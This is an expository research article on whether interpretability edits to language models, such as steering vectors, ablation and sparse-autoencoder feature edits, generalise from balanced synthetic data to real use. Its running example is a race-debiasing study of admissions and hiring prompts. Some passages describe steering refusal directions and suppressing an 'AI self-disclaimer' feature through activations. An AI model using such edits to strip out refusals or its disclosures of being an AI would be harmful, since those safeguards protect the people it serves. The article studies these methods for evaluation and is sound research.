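# Whether edits to interpretable features carry over from controlled datasets to real-world use

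## What a feature intervention is and which data shape it

A feature intervention is an edit to the numbers inside a language model while it runs, aimed at one concept. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) used one to try to reduce racial bias in admissions decisions. They located the part of the model's internal state that varied with an applicant's race and averaged it out. They located it using computer-generated profiles that all filled one prompt template, so it is unclear whether the edit would also work on real applications.

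Rewriting the prompt or training the model further can also change a model's behaviour. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), internal edits usually need less data than further training, leave the model's parameters unchanged and take little compute to run. The paper also describes the hope that an edit that acts on what the model has learned, rather than on the wording of a prompt, might work more reliably when the context changes.

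### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Gemma 2B Instruct, one of the two models in the admissions study, has 18 layers, and each activation has 2,048 numbers.

Single entries of that vector tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions instead. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in activation space. A feature is a direction that people can interpret as a concept. If $u$ is such a direction with length 1, the projection $\langle v,u\rangle$ (the sum of the products of matching entries of $v$ and $u$) measures how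 far the activation $v$ extends along $u$.

With labelled examples, finding a direction is easy: average the activations on prompts that contain the concept, average them on prompts that don't, and subtract. The result is a steering vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

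$$z(v)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}v+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat v=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i z_i(v)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of SAE feature $i$, $z_i(v)$ is its activation value on the token, and $\sigma$ sets low values to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|v-\hat v\|^2$ plus a penalty on active features, which keeps most of the $z_i$ at zero. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Editing a feature cannot directly change the unexplained part, which is up to 35% of the variance.

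In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models. They call the dictionary entries "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts the model supposedly represents. This caution is reasonable because an SAE feature has only a number when training ends, and it gets a name only when a person or another model looks at the texts on which it fires.

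### Three kinds of edit

Steering adds a multiple of the direction, ablation removes whatever lies along it, and affine concept editing moves the projection to a fixed neutral value $b$:

$$\text{steering: } v'=v+c\,u$$
$$\text{ablation: } v'=v-\langle v,u\rangle u$$
$$\text{affine concept editing: } v'=v-(\langle v,u\rangle-b)\,u$$

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let the first coordinate be the race direction, $u=(1,0)$, and the second hold everything else. Suppose activations average $(6,2)$ for one group of applicants and $(4,2)$ for another, so the midpoint along $u$ is $b=5$. We then edit the activations of one applicant from each group.

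| Edit | Applicant at (6.5, 3) | Applicant at (4.5, 1) | Difference left along $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, $c=-2$ | (4.5, 3) | (2.5, 1) | 2 |
| Ablation | (0, 3) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Affine concept editing, $b=5$ | (5, 3) | (5, 1) | 0 |

Steering shifts both applicants equally, so it preserves the difference between them. It is useful for increasing or reducing a behaviour, but poorly suited to making two groups look alike. Ablation removes the difference but puts both activations four units below the lower group's average, at a value the later layers may never have received as input. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object to ablation because it treats zero as the point where a concept is absent, although typical activations often lie far from zero. In one of their models, a recurrent network, ablation produced gibberish.

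The value of $b$ is also a choice. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) uses the midpoint between two demographic groups, as in the example. Marshall and colleagues studied refusal, a model's habit of declining harmful requests, where examples without refusal do count as absence. They set $b$ to the average over those examples, then add a chosen multiple of the difference between the two averages, so that a multiple of 0 gives the non-refusing average and 1 gives the refusing one. In both studies $b$ is an average over particular prompts, and activations on other text may have a different average.

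Edits to SAE features follow the same logic with one twist. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, fix feature $f$ at a value $\alpha$, decode, and add back the reconstruction error $v-\hat v$. Most terms cancel, which leaves

$$v'=v+(\alpha-z_f(v))\,d_f$$

This intervention is steering by an amount that varies from token to token. Setting $\alpha=0$ ablates the SAE feature, which has no effect on tokens where the feature is inactive. Ablation by projection, in contrast, changes any activation that has a component along the direction. Zeroing an SAE feature therefore relies on the encoder to activate the feature on the right tokens in whatever text the model is given.

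### Detection and control

A feature detects a concept if it fires when the concept is present, and it controls a behaviour if editing it changes that behaviour. Templeton and colleagues treat these as separate claims, "specificity" and "influence on behavior", that each need their own evidence. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) likewise holds that activation evidence alone does not establish a causal contribution.

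In practice, what activates a feature can differ from what amplifying it does. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives SAE features in Gemma 2 an input score and an output score. Both use the tokens that the feature's direction should promote according to the model's output weights. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are among these tokens, and the output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises their probability. One early-layer feature fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of practically zero. Amplifying it moderately had no effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A later-layer feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write fluent sentences about hair.

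Features rarely had high values on both scores. When Arad and colleagues dropped the features with low output scores, the rest steered better, while dropping the same number at random did not significantly improve steering. On the steering benchmark AxBench, their filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of the 9B model, but only from 0.387 to 0.470 at a later one. The output score is also measured with a single neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and one large steering factor, so it is evidence of control only on that prompt.

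The effect of steering a feature also depends on strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied an SAE feature in a small Qwen model that was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" based on its top-activating texts. Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Adding the feature's direction at high strength lowered the rate to 0%. At about half that strength, the model replaced the disclaimer with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those samples were fully coherent. Steering a similar feature in the negative direction in a Gemma model produced a cleaner switch, to a collective "we". The label described the texts that activated the feature but poorly predicted the effect of steering.

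### Four places where data enter

Data shape a feature edit at four points, and a single study can use a different data source at each. Jørgensen and Hansen's experiment on Gemma 2 is an example.

| Use of data | What it settles | Source in Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Training the dictionary | Which directions are on offer | Gemma Scope, trained on text like that used to pretrain Gemma 1 |
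| Choosing the feature | Which direction stands for the concept | Posts from Stack Exchange forums, with the tags that users gave them |
| Setting the strength | The value of $\alpha$ (elsewhere $c$ or $b$) | Steered answers to 20 instructions drawn from the Alpaca-Eval set |
| Evaluating | The effect that readers see reported | Held-out answers from the same draw, which GPT-4o rated |

The examples behind the choice of feature and strength are the selection data. The deployment distribution is the mix of inputs that the model meets in actual use, and any of the four sources can differ from it. (A steering vector needs no dictionary, so there the list has three entries.)

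Most dictionaries are trained on general text. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of theirs on base models, before instruction tuning, and ran most evaluations on the same distribution as the training text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen applied SAEs to three instruction-tuned models, but two of the SAEs were trained on the base versions. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) cites earlier findings that SAEs trained on random or out-of-distribution data often capture artifacts of the dataset. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), which studies images, adds that the reconstruction objective does not explicitly guarantee how features behave outside the training distribution. However, Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries only on text, and their Golden Gate Bridge feature also fires on pictures of the bridge. A mismatch between the dictionary's training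 data and the data it is used on therefore does not necessarily make an edit fail, though a low reconstruction error does not guarantee that the edit will work.

The strength of an edit can only be judged relative to the activations it changes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured the average length of the activation vectors on six prompts and found about 1,577 in Qwen, 772 in Gemma and 35 in Llama. A coefficient of 10 is therefore a large edit in Llama and a very small one in Qwen. In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic used accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to set its usable range of strengths, and then measured social bias on other questions.

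Holding out part of a dataset for evaluation guards against choosing an intervention strength that happens to suit a few prompts, but if every prompt in the dataset is of one kind, the held-out prompts can't show whether that strength works on other kinds.

Researchers select features on artificial data mostly because race in real applications may be correlated with schools, neighbourhoods and activities, and a direction learned from such data could pick up any of these. Nguyen and Tan built a uniform dataset, in which each variable takes each of its values with equal probability: a grade average between 1.0 and 4.0, zero to eight activities, zero to three strong letters, and a name that suggests the applicant's race. An average of 1.2 is as common as one of 3.9, which is unrealistic. But grades are unrelated to names by construction, so a difference between groups of names is hard to attribute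 to grades.

Artificial profiles also allow counterfactual pairs, in which a researcher runs the same profile under two names and sees both decisions, whereas a real applicant has one name and gets one decision. Nguyen and Tan modelled their tasks on Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's 2004 field experiment on hiring discrimination. They balanced the pairs by outcome, so that the name change should flip as many decisions as it leaves unchanged, and a direction could not score well by always producing the same answer. More generally, a balanced dataset is one in which groups or concepts are equally frequent and uncorrelated by design.

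Karvonen and Marks say they took their directions from synthetic prompts both to isolate the attribute and to test whether those directions generalise to real résumés.

### The question in exact terms

Let $B(x)$ be some behaviour of the model on input $x$. For admissions it could be the size of the gap, in percentage points, between the chances of a "Yes" for two copies of an application that differ only in the name. The effect of the edit on that input is

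$$D(x)=B_{\text{edited}}(x)-B_{\text{original}}(x)$$

Let $S$ be the distribution of the selection data and $P$ the deployment distribution. We can test whether an edit carries over by comparing $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}[D(x)]$ with $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[D(x)]$. For example, if an edit shrinks the gap by an average of 10 points under $S$ and 9 points under $P$, it has carried over almost fully. If it shrinks the gap by only 1 point under $P$, it has lost most of its effect, and if the gap grows by 4 points, the effect has reversed. The edit's direction and strength must be the same in both measurements. Refitting them on deployment data is a useful test of whether the method works there, but it provides little evidence about the original edit.

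The averages can mislead when $D(x)$ varies a lot, because gains on one group of inputs can cancel losses on another. $D$ is also harder to measure on deployment data than on selection data, because real applications don't come in matched pairs that differ only in the applicant's race. Researchers can create the matching application by changing the name, as long as nothing else in the file reveals the applicant's race.

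The same comparison applies to off-target effects, which are changes in behaviour that an edit was not meant to alter. Anthropic steered a feature that fires on discussions of gender bias and found that, between the lowest and highest strengths in the usable range, the model's gender-bias score rose by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. We can measure such changes by replacing $B$ with the age-bias score, or with accuracy on unrelated questions, and averaging again under $S$ and under $P$. However, the selection data may contain no inputs on which the damage would show. For example, if every admissions profile calls for a "Yes" or "No" answer, we can't tell from those answers whether the edit has made the model's prose worse.

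## Why a feature chosen on balanced data can act differently on natural data

An edit has the same effect $D(x)$ on a given text under $S$ and $P$ because the network is the same. The mix of texts differs, which changes the average effect, the concept a researcher reads into a feature, and sometimes the feature a selection procedure picks. Six mechanisms can produce these changes. The worked examples use invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, while measured numbers appear with the name of a study.

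### One neuron, three apparent meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration that the concept a direction appears to represent can depend on the dataset. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, represents a whole sentence as a vector. They examined single entries of this vector, called neurons, and collected the ten sentences with the highest values for each one. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia reported events and began with a date, while those from a sample of novels described characters pulling a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

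Many other neurons behaved the same way. Annotators read sets of ten sentences from four corpora without knowing whether a set contained top-activating or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets for neurons and in 14% of the sets of random sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the corpora. Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%), so a readable pattern in a direction's top examples is weak evidence that the model uses that direction for anything in particular.

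Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how sentences are arranged in activation space. The four corpora occupy separate regions, and within each region, sentences on similar topics lie close together. The sentences furthest along a direction therefore often share a topic, but that topic can change with the corpus. Some directions did keep a meaning across corpora. The researchers tested whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation increased. This was true of 23–30% of neuron–token pairs in any single corpus and 1.9% in all four together, a small share but far more than chance would produce.

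The BERT study measured what activates a neuron and made no edits. It also covered one old model, mainly at its last layer, and examined neurons instead of SAE features. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) responds that consistent behaviour means more when the top examples come from several sub-corpora, as its own did, but acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its highest values in only one kind of text. The BERT paper's most relevant point for edits is its warning that using concept directions to mitigate bias without validating them on multiple datasets could have unintended effects.

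### Rare concepts

Suppose an SAE feature fires on 90% of inputs that contain a concept and on 5% of inputs that don't. Its precision is the share of its firings that are correct. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that contain the concept, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{0.90\,\pi}{0.90\,\pi+0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

A balanced dataset has $\pi=0.5$, which gives a precision of 95%. If the concept occurs in 1% of natural inputs, the precision is 15%, although the feature responds to each kind of input exactly as before. The table shows the effects of an edit that zeroes the feature, assuming that editing an input with the concept has a benefit of 1 and editing one without it does harm of 0.2. These two values are also invented.

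| In 10,000 inputs | Concept in 50% | Concept in 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct firings | 4,500 | 90 |
| False firings | 250 | 495 |
| Precision | 95% | 15% |
| Net benefit of the edit | +4,450 | −9 |

Steering with a constant vector changes every token, whether or not the feature fires. This includes tokens in inputs that lack the concept, where there is nothing to correct. In this example, those inputs make up 50% of the balanced data and 99% of the natural data.

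A base rate of 1% is not extreme. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial activations with known concepts, gives its concepts frequencies from 40% down to 0.05% and scores each SAE feature on precision and recall. With the 90% true-positive rate and 5% false-positive rate above, precision would be 92% for a concept with a frequency of 40% and below 1% for one with a frequency of 0.05%.

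The false-firing rate can also change with the data. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on sentences in which one of two named people gives the other an object and the correct next word is the recipient's name. He selected SAE features that fired when a particular name was the answer. On prompts with a different answer, these features fired 1% of the time at first, 3% after he replaced the places and objects, and 4% after he rephrased the sentence. They still fired every time the name was the answer. If a name is the answer in 1% of inputs, an increase in the false-firing rate from 1% to 4% would cut precision, the share of firings that are correct, from about 50% to 20%.

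The area under the ROC curve, the usual summary of a detector's performance, stayed at a perfect 1.00 throughout. It measures how well a feature ranks inputs with the concept above inputs without it, so neither the base rate nor the choice of threshold affects it. Raising the threshold solved the problem in this case. On a mixture of original and changed prompts, it cut false firings to about 0% while still catching 99% of correct cases. A monitor can use this fix, but an edit that sets a feature to zero wherever it fires has no such threshold unless the researcher adds one.

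### A different mix of groups

An edit can help some kinds of input and harm others. Suppose an edit to an admissions model changes a fairness score by +0.30 on short profiles, +0.05 on profiles with a letter and −0.05 on full essays. A balanced dataset gives the three groups equal weight, but in actual use they might make up 5%, 15% and 80% of the files:

$$\tfrac13(0.30+0.05-0.05)=+0.10$$
$$0.05(0.30)+0.15(0.05)+0.80(-0.05)=-0.0175$$

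The average effect changes from a clear improvement to a slight harm (about −0.02), even though the effect within each group is the same in both lines.

If the group effects and the natural shares are known, the second line can be computed without a new experiment. Statisticians have worked out when this is legitimate. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the New York effect is the average of the age-specific effects, weighted by New York's age distribution. In the notation for feature edits, with $g$ for a group, the formula is

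$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[D]=\sum_g P(g)\;\mathbb{E}_{S}[D\mid g]$$

The right formula for carrying a result from one population to another depends on why the populations differ, which the data may not show. In a second example, Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language proficiency, which is correlated with age but doesn't influence the outcome. If New Yorkers merely acquire language skills earlier and the cities have the same age distribution, the Los Angeles result applies to New York without reweighting. If the difference in skills comes from a difference in age, the effect may change. The data on skills, treatment and outcome can be identical in the two cases.

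Pearl and Bareinboim record such knowledge in a "selection diagram", a causal graph with extra nodes that point to the variables whose mechanisms may differ between the populations. If no such node points to an outcome, the diagram assumes that the same mechanism produces it in both populations. *Variable selection for transportability* (2019) gives the practical rule of measuring the characteristics that both modify the effect and are distributed differently in the two populations. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016) likewise requires the graph to include every cause of the outcome whose distribution differs.

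Language models meet part of the condition automatically, because the same network with the same edit gives the same $D(x)$ for the same text. The formula would therefore always hold if each group were a single text. But researchers group texts by a few coarse labels, and a label can cover different texts in the two datasets.

For instance, suppose an edit has an effect of +0.30 on forms and −0.05 on essays, and the researcher records only whether each file is short or long. If 90% of the short files in the selection data are forms, the measured effect on short files is $0.9(0.30)+0.1(-0.05)=0.265$. If only 20% of short files in actual use are forms, the true effect is $0.2(0.30)+0.8(-0.05)=0.02$. Reweighting by length would still use 0.265 for short files. Reweighting also can't account for a group missing from the selection data, since that group has no measured effect to weight.

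### Correlated attributes

A small model shows what balancing a dataset achieves and what it leaves undone. Let $c$ be the concept and $z$ another attribute, each $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, with correlation $r$. For race in an application, $z$ could be a neighbourhood. Let the activation be

$$h=c\,u+z\,v+\text{noise}$$

where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 and the noise has mean zero whatever the values of $c$ and $z$. Among inputs with $c=+1$, the average of $z$ is $r$, and among inputs with $c=-1$ it is $-r$. The difference of means that defines a steering vector is therefore

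$$\mathbb{E}[h\mid c=+1]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid c=-1]=2u+2r\,v$$

In balanced data $r=0$, so the difference isolates $u$. Ablating $u$ leaves $zv$ plus noise. Because $z$ contains no information about $c$ in balanced data, guessing $c$ from what remains succeeds half the time. But if $r=0.6$ in natural data, guessing that $c$ equals $z$ is right with probability $(1+r)/2$, or 80%. Removing the same direction would therefore appear to stop the model from telling the groups apart when tested on balanced data, but not when tested on natural data.

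Learning the direction from natural data has a different drawback. With $r=0.6$, the difference of means is $2u+1.2v$. Ablating along it equalises the average activations of the two $c$ groups, but also shrinks the distance between the averages of the two $z$ groups from 2.33 to 1.10, while ablating $u$ alone leaves 2.00. If $z$ were a qualification that ought to influence the decision, this loss would be an off-target effect. Nguyen and Tan's uniform profiles avoid it by making $r$ zero, but they don't test whether the model would fall back on $z$.

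A coordinate can also correlate with the output even though the model doesn't use it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an extreme case in which two coordinates of an activation are always equal and the output depends only on the second. A linear probe, which predicts the output from activations by regression, finds a perfect relation between the first coordinate and the output. This implies that adding 1 to the first coordinate will raise the output by 1. The actual effect is 0, because the edit doesn't change the second coordinate, as it would have changed in the data.

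Guo and colleagues then compared two ways of predicting the effect of ablating an SAE feature, in four models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. One used a probe fitted to activations, and the other used the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each coordinate. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The probe scored below chance because a prediction of zero counted as wrong and the probe was applied only to the last token, where many of the features never fired. Even so, the strength of a feature's correlation with a behaviour poorly predicted the effect of removing it.

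In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tried to make four models write about simple topics such as coffee or chess. Directions taken from each model's output vocabulary worked better than probes and steering vectors fitted to labelled text. Bhalla and colleagues name spurious correlations as a likely reason.

### Neutral values and strengths from the wrong data

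In the earlier two-dimensional example of affine concept editing, the groups averaged 6 and 4 along the race direction, and the neutral value was $b=5$. Suppose both averages are 3 units higher in real applications, at 9 and 7, perhaps because the files are longer. Moving every activation to 5 still removes the difference between the groups. But the midpoint is now 8, so the edit puts every applicant's activation 3 units below the midpoint and 2 units below the lower group's average. Affine editing is meant to avoid this kind of displacement, but here it causes it because $b$ came from other data.

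With SAE features, an edit that strengthens a concept on the selection data can weaken it on natural text. Suppose a feature's typical value is 4 in the selection data, and a researcher fixes it at $\alpha=8$ to amplify it. On those data, the edit typically adds 4 units. If the feature's typical value on natural text is 10, the same edit typically subtracts 2 units and suppresses the concept.

Bhalla and colleagues note that setting a feature to the same constant can have very different effects across tokens and prompts. They therefore set an SAE feature to a multiple of the largest feature value in the same activation, so that the edit scales with the activation. The multiple must still be tuned for each model and method, which requires data.

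An edit's effect is also not proportional to its strength over a wide range. When Guo and colleagues moved activations along a feature's direction by an amount matched to its highest observed activation, the gradient almost always predicted the sign of the effect. At five times that distance, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size for most features. A coefficient that is moderate relative to the features' values in the selection data can fall in this larger range on text where those values are much lower.

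The SAE may also describe new data badly. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) steers CLIP, a model that matches images with text, through SAE features. Steering improved classification on all six datasets when the SAEs were trained on the target images. The paper warns that an edit that helps on familiar data can become harmful when the SAE reconstructs the images poorly. It proposes measuring how much of each input's variance the SAE leaves unexplained, and skipping the edit when that share is high. The evidence comes from image classification, but the check needs no labels, so language-model researchers could run it on text from actual use.

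### Signals of the template

A selection procedure picks the feature that best separates the two sets of examples, and in uniform data that feature may track the format. Suppose a dataset has 100 texts with step-by-step reasoning and 100 direct answers, and the word "wait" occurs in 95 of the reasoning texts and 2 of the direct answers. Feature A fires on that word, so its firing rates differ by 0.93. Feature B tracks reasoning itself, but imperfectly. It fires on 90 reasoning texts and 8 direct answers, a difference of 0.82, so the procedure would pick A. If "wait" occurs in 20% of natural reasoning texts and 15% of other natural texts, A's difference drops to 0.05, while B's could stay at 0.82.

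In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested real features for this failure. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 SAE features whose activations differed most between reasoning and other text. They then inserted a few of the tokens most strongly associated with each feature into text without reasoning. This activated 45–90% of the features, depending on the combination. For the rest, a language model wrote texts without reasoning that activated the feature, or paraphrased reasoning so that the feature stopped firing. No feature passed all the tests. The standard was strict, since a feature could pass only if wording did not affect it at all. A feature that fires on "wait" can still be useful where reasoning always comes with that word, but it will not be reliable where people phrase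 their reasoning differently.

Ma and colleagues also suggest why SAEs may favour such cues. They model a reasoning activation as a fixed cue of size $a$ along one direction plus a varied part of overall size $b$ spread over $k-1$ others. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$ on the sum of the feature values, the best sparse code shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets any smaller than that to zero. In an invented example with $a=b=1$, 100 varied directions and $\lambda=0.5$, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.75 and keeps 56% of its squared size. The varied coordinates are typically about 0.1, well below the cut-off of 0.25, and by the paper's bound they keep at most 1.4% of their squared size on average. The calculation is idealised and assumes a perfect dictionary, and Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their tests, not as an account of SAE training.

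A feature can also detect the right thing in a new template but lose influence over the model's output. In Munigety's experiment, zeroing a name feature reduced the model's preference for the correct name by an average of 0.89 logits (the raw scores behind the model's probabilities). The reduction was still 0.79 with new places and objects, but only 0.42 when the sentence was rephrased. After the rephrasing, the features still fired almost as strongly as before, and the model's overall preference for the correct name fell by only 14%. The feature for "Mary" kept most of its effect, while the effect of the one for "Sid" fell from 0.85 to 0.08. On names outside the selection data, none of the ten selected features was the strongest, and other SAE features took their place. These results come from one small model and one task, and they don't show which computation took over after the rephrasing.

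Guo and colleagues prove more generally that correlations, differences of means and probe scores cannot always establish even the sign of an edit's effect. If all prompts share a prefix, the activations on that prefix never vary. Two models could then produce the same output for every activation in the dataset, and so have identical statistics, yet respond in opposite ways when an edit moves the constant part. In the study's evaluation, each group contained at most eleven prompts, and nearly all of a typical steering edit pointed in directions along which those prompts' activations did not differ. Running the edit or computing the gradient provides the missing information, but only for the prompts tested.

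Equal class sizes don't prevent any of this. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 solutions that earned a high reward in training and 1,000 that earned a low one, hoping to find features of good reasoning. But 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones had a boxed final answer, and the high-reward ones were much longer. A classifier given only the length, the boxed answer and whether the reasoning section was properly closed separated the classes with an area under the ROC curve of 0.70, though with a wide margin of 0.20. They conclude that their features mostly reflect whether a solution is complete.

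### The best of many features

Even with well-designed data, choosing the feature with the largest measured effect overstates that effect. Suppose that none of 16,384 features does anything. A researcher measures the effect of editing each one on 200 examples, and individual results have a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of each average is

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{200}}\approx 0.035$$

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of the 16,384 is about 4.1 standard errors in absolute value, so the top-scoring feature appears to have an effect of about 0.15 even though its expected effect on fresh examples is zero. If one feature in the dictionary had a true effect of 0.10, some feature with no effect would outscore it about nine times in ten.

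Adding examples reduces the exaggeration more than shortening the list of features does. With 2,000 examples, the highest-scoring feature with no real effect would appear to have an effect of about 0.05. Cutting the list to 100 features while keeping 200 examples would lower this only to about 0.10. SAE features are correlated, which usually makes the exaggeration smaller than it would be if they were independent, but researchers who try several layers and strengths have more candidates to choose from.

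The study by Nagilla and colleagues shows how much selecting features can change a result. They measured class separation with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when two classes overlap and approaches 1 when they form tight, separate clusters. The score was 0.005 with all 16,384 features. It rose to 0.79, measured on the same examples, after they kept only the features that individually separated the classes and mapped the examples using those features. Chance alone doesn't explain the rise, since a similar procedure on an SAE trained on ordinary text reached only 0.02. Their own SAE had been trained on the selected solutions, so both the dictionary and the choice of features were fitted to that dataset.

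One remedy is to limit the expected share of false discoveries. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this for 512 very active SAE features in Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. He gave each feature a "knockoff", an artificial variable that imitates its correlations with the other features but has no relation of its own to the sentiment of the review. A feature passed if it predicted sentiment better than its knockoff by a large enough margin. With a limit of 10%, 129 features passed, of which up to about 13 would be expected to be false.

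Enkhbayar describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but this is too strong because a feature can also fail such a test for lack of data. The guarantee also assumes that activations are normally distributed, which fits SAE features only roughly because they are zero most of the time. Finally, the test measures prediction only within one set of film reviews. A feature could pass it by responding to a phrase that only film critics use, and editing that feature might not affect the sentiment of anything else the model writes.

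## A race subspace found on uniform applicant profiles and tried on changed prompts

Nguyen and Tan tested whether their edit carries over by applying it to prompts that differed in task, layout or way of indicating race from those they had used to find it. All the prompts were artificial, so the study provides no direct evidence about real applications. But an edit that fails when a paragraph becomes a list is unlikely to work on real applications, which differ more from the original prompts.

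### Two simplified decisions

In the Admissions task, the prompt asks whether an officer should admit a named applicant to one of 20 universities. It gives the applicant's grade average, clubs and recommendation letters, adds that the university accepts only 1% of applicants, and asks for a "Yes" or "No". The Hiring task does the same for 40 jobs, with years of experience, a degree and employee referrals. Only the first name suggests race. Nguyen and Tan drew it from lists of 100 names for each of four groups (Asian, Black, Latino and White).

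They chose the wording partly because it produced bias. On other prompts, the models sometimes accepted everyone, rejected everyone or treated the groups alike, which left no bias to correct. Gemma 2B Instruct therefore received profiles as running text, and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct received them as a bulleted list.

With these prompts, Gemma admitted 26% more White than Black applicants, and LLaMA hired 60% more Asian than White applicants. Telling the models to be fair did not solve the problem. These results come from two small models from 2024. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models on 24,024 paired job postings each and found that the direction of racial bias in hiring has reversed across model generations.

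For each edit, Nguyen and Tan report a BiasScore and the change in the average acceptance rate, in percentage points. BiasScore measures how much acceptance differs between the racial groups, from 0 (no difference) to 50. Gemma's original BiasScore in Admissions was 13.54, more than the 12.25-point gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest overall acceptance rates. The score therefore seems to include differences within smaller sets of profiles, which can cancel out in the overall rates.

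### How distributed alignment search works

A subspace is a set of directions together with all their combinations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search. This method looks for a subspace that carries one variable, here race, by learning a rotation of activation space with gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed.

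Training uses pairs of profiles, a "target" and a "source". In one of Nguyen and Tan's examples, the target is Scott, who has a 3.46 average, eight clubs and two letters and is applying to Harvard. The source is Deandre, who has a 1.61 average, no clubs and one letter and is applying to Northwestern. Nguyen and Tan first run the model on Scott's profile with Deandre's name in it. The answer changes from "Yes" to "No", so a correct edit of race should also produce "No".

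The second step tries to get that answer without touching the text. Let $H(t)$ and $H(s)$ be the activations for target and source at some layer and token, $P_R$ the projection onto a candidate subspace $R$, and $P_R^{\perp}$ the projection onto everything perpendicular to it. The edit swaps the part inside $R$:

$$H(t)'=P_R^{\perp}H(t)+P_R\,H(s)$$

If $R$ were the first coordinate, with $H(t)=(6.5,3)$ and $H(s)=(4.5,1)$, the edited activation would be $(4.5,3)$. The model then finishes its computation from the edited activation. Training adjusts $R$ to minimise the cross-entropy between the model's output and the correct answer, which is low when the model gives that answer a high probability.

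In another pair, the target is Gustavo, who has a 3.69 average, and the source is Mei, who has a 1.73 average and no letters. Giving Gustavo the name Mei should change the answer from "No" to "Yes". A subspace that also carried grades would tend to push the answer toward "No" because Mei's profile is weak, so training discourages such a subspace.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of test pairs for which the swap gives the correct answer. Because the pairs are balanced, leaving every answer unchanged would score about 50%. Nguyen and Tan searched every layer and several token positions. Gemma reached at most 66% at the last token of the name. At the final token of the prompt, it reached 85% at layer 10 for Admissions and 84% at layer 12 for Hiring. The model computes its answer at the final token, so any influence of race on the answer must reach that token by the last layer.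 Names also differ in length, so their tokens don't line up between source and target.

The size of the subspace is a separate choice. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant that learns the size along with the rotation. Nguyen and Tan found that smaller subspaces removed bias better but needed more training examples, and settled on 500 dimensions for Gemma, about a quarter of the activation's 2,048, and 1,000 for LLaMA. A quarter of the dimensions is large for one concept. *RAVEL* (2024), which evaluates methods for separating the attributes a model represents, learns subspaces with far fewer dimensions than the activation.

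### Results on the original prompts

Swapping shows that a subspace carries race, but reducing bias requires an edit that treats all applicants alike. Nguyen and Tan tried two:

$$\text{race averaging: } H'=P_R^{\perp}H+P_R\,\bar H$$
$$\text{race projection: } H'=P_R^{\perp}H$$

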